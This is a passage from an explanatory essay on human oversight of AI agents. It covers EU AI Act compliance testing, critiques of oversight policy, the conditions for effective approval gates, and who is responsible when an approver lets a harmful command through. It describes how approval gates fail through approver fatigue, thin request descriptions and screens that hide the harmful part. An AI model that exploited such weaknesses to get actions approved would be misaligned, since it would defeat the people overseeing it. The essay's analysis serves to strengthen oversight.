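Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that overseers had training and that a stop button exists, but not that the oversight works. An empirical test can show whether overseers detect bad outputs, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not hold in another setting. They suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when a checklist leaves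 the answer unclear.

Regulators' guidance currently tends to take the form of checklists. In May, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published one that calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk is high (EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, its items include logs, performance indicators, analysis of the causes of failures, and whether operators have the authority to override the system. A catch rate from seeded tests would be an obvious performance indicator. The cost objection is weaker for approval gates than for most human oversight, because the harness already delivers the requests and records the answers.

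### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Green also found that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human check instead of fixing the algorithm or deciding not to use it. Requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve this if people still can't provide it.

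The reply that a weak check is better than none assumes that the agent would have the same powers without the check. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000, a reviewer who catches as little as Anthropic's testers did still leaves an expected loss of about $43. If the company would never have let the agent take such actions without an approver, the check has increased the expected loss from zero to about $43 per action. So whether Green is right about a particular check depends largely on what the organisation would have allowed without it.

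Other researchers accept much of the criticism and try to work out when oversight can succeed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer needs four things: enough power to change what happens, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An out-of-band gate gives the approver the power to stop the action. But the approver lacks suitable access to the facts if the request contains only the agent's description, and answering fifty prompts in a row weakens self-control.

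Green's evidence also comes from government algorithms, many of which make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Officials often can't tell whether such a prediction is right. Good design is more likely to help a manager approving a refund, who can check it against the order. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was visible, which supports Green.

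Green would keep people in decisions but require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case before the agency went ahead. A company could do something similar by running seeded tests before it gives an agent new powers, and withholding those powers if the catch rate is too low. Such evidence matters more as oversight rules spread. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in the US public sector, and questions whether it keeps officials accountable.

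### Who answers for a reflex approval?

When an approved action causes harm, the log contains the approver's name, so that person is the easiest to blame. Green argues that oversight policies encourage this because they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who used the system. One of Green's cases is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a face recognition system produced a false match.

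European regulators have rejected this shift in responsibility. EDPS (2025) states that adding a human should not serve "as a means to deflect accountability" for a system's decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports a similar view from the Dutch data protection authority, whose consultation document states that the responsibility of people who assess algorithmic decisions "should not lie with the assessor alone". These statements concern organisations' duties under data protection law, while contracts and national liability law determine who pays for a mistaken refund or a deleted database.

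The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose also help divide moral responsibility, because an overseer who lacks power, facts or self-control is, they argue, not fully responsible. A manager who gets two refund requests a week, sees the full order and has time to read it is largely responsible for approving a bad one. A developer who approves a dangerous command after fifty other prompts in the same session bears some responsibility, but whoever decided to send that many prompts bears more. If the screen hid the harmful part, the screen's designer bears most of the responsibility.

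To tell these cases apart afterwards, the organisation needs to record the approver's answer, what the screen showed, and how many other requests the approver had that day. A company that knows from tests that its approvers catch one harmful request in seven, and still relies on them to protect its customers' data, can't reasonably blame the approver who misses the next one. A company that never measured the catch rate is also in a weak position, because it could have done so. But the approver remains responsible for choices that the system's design didn't force on them, such as giving a colleague their phone and PIN so that requests don't pile up during a holiday.
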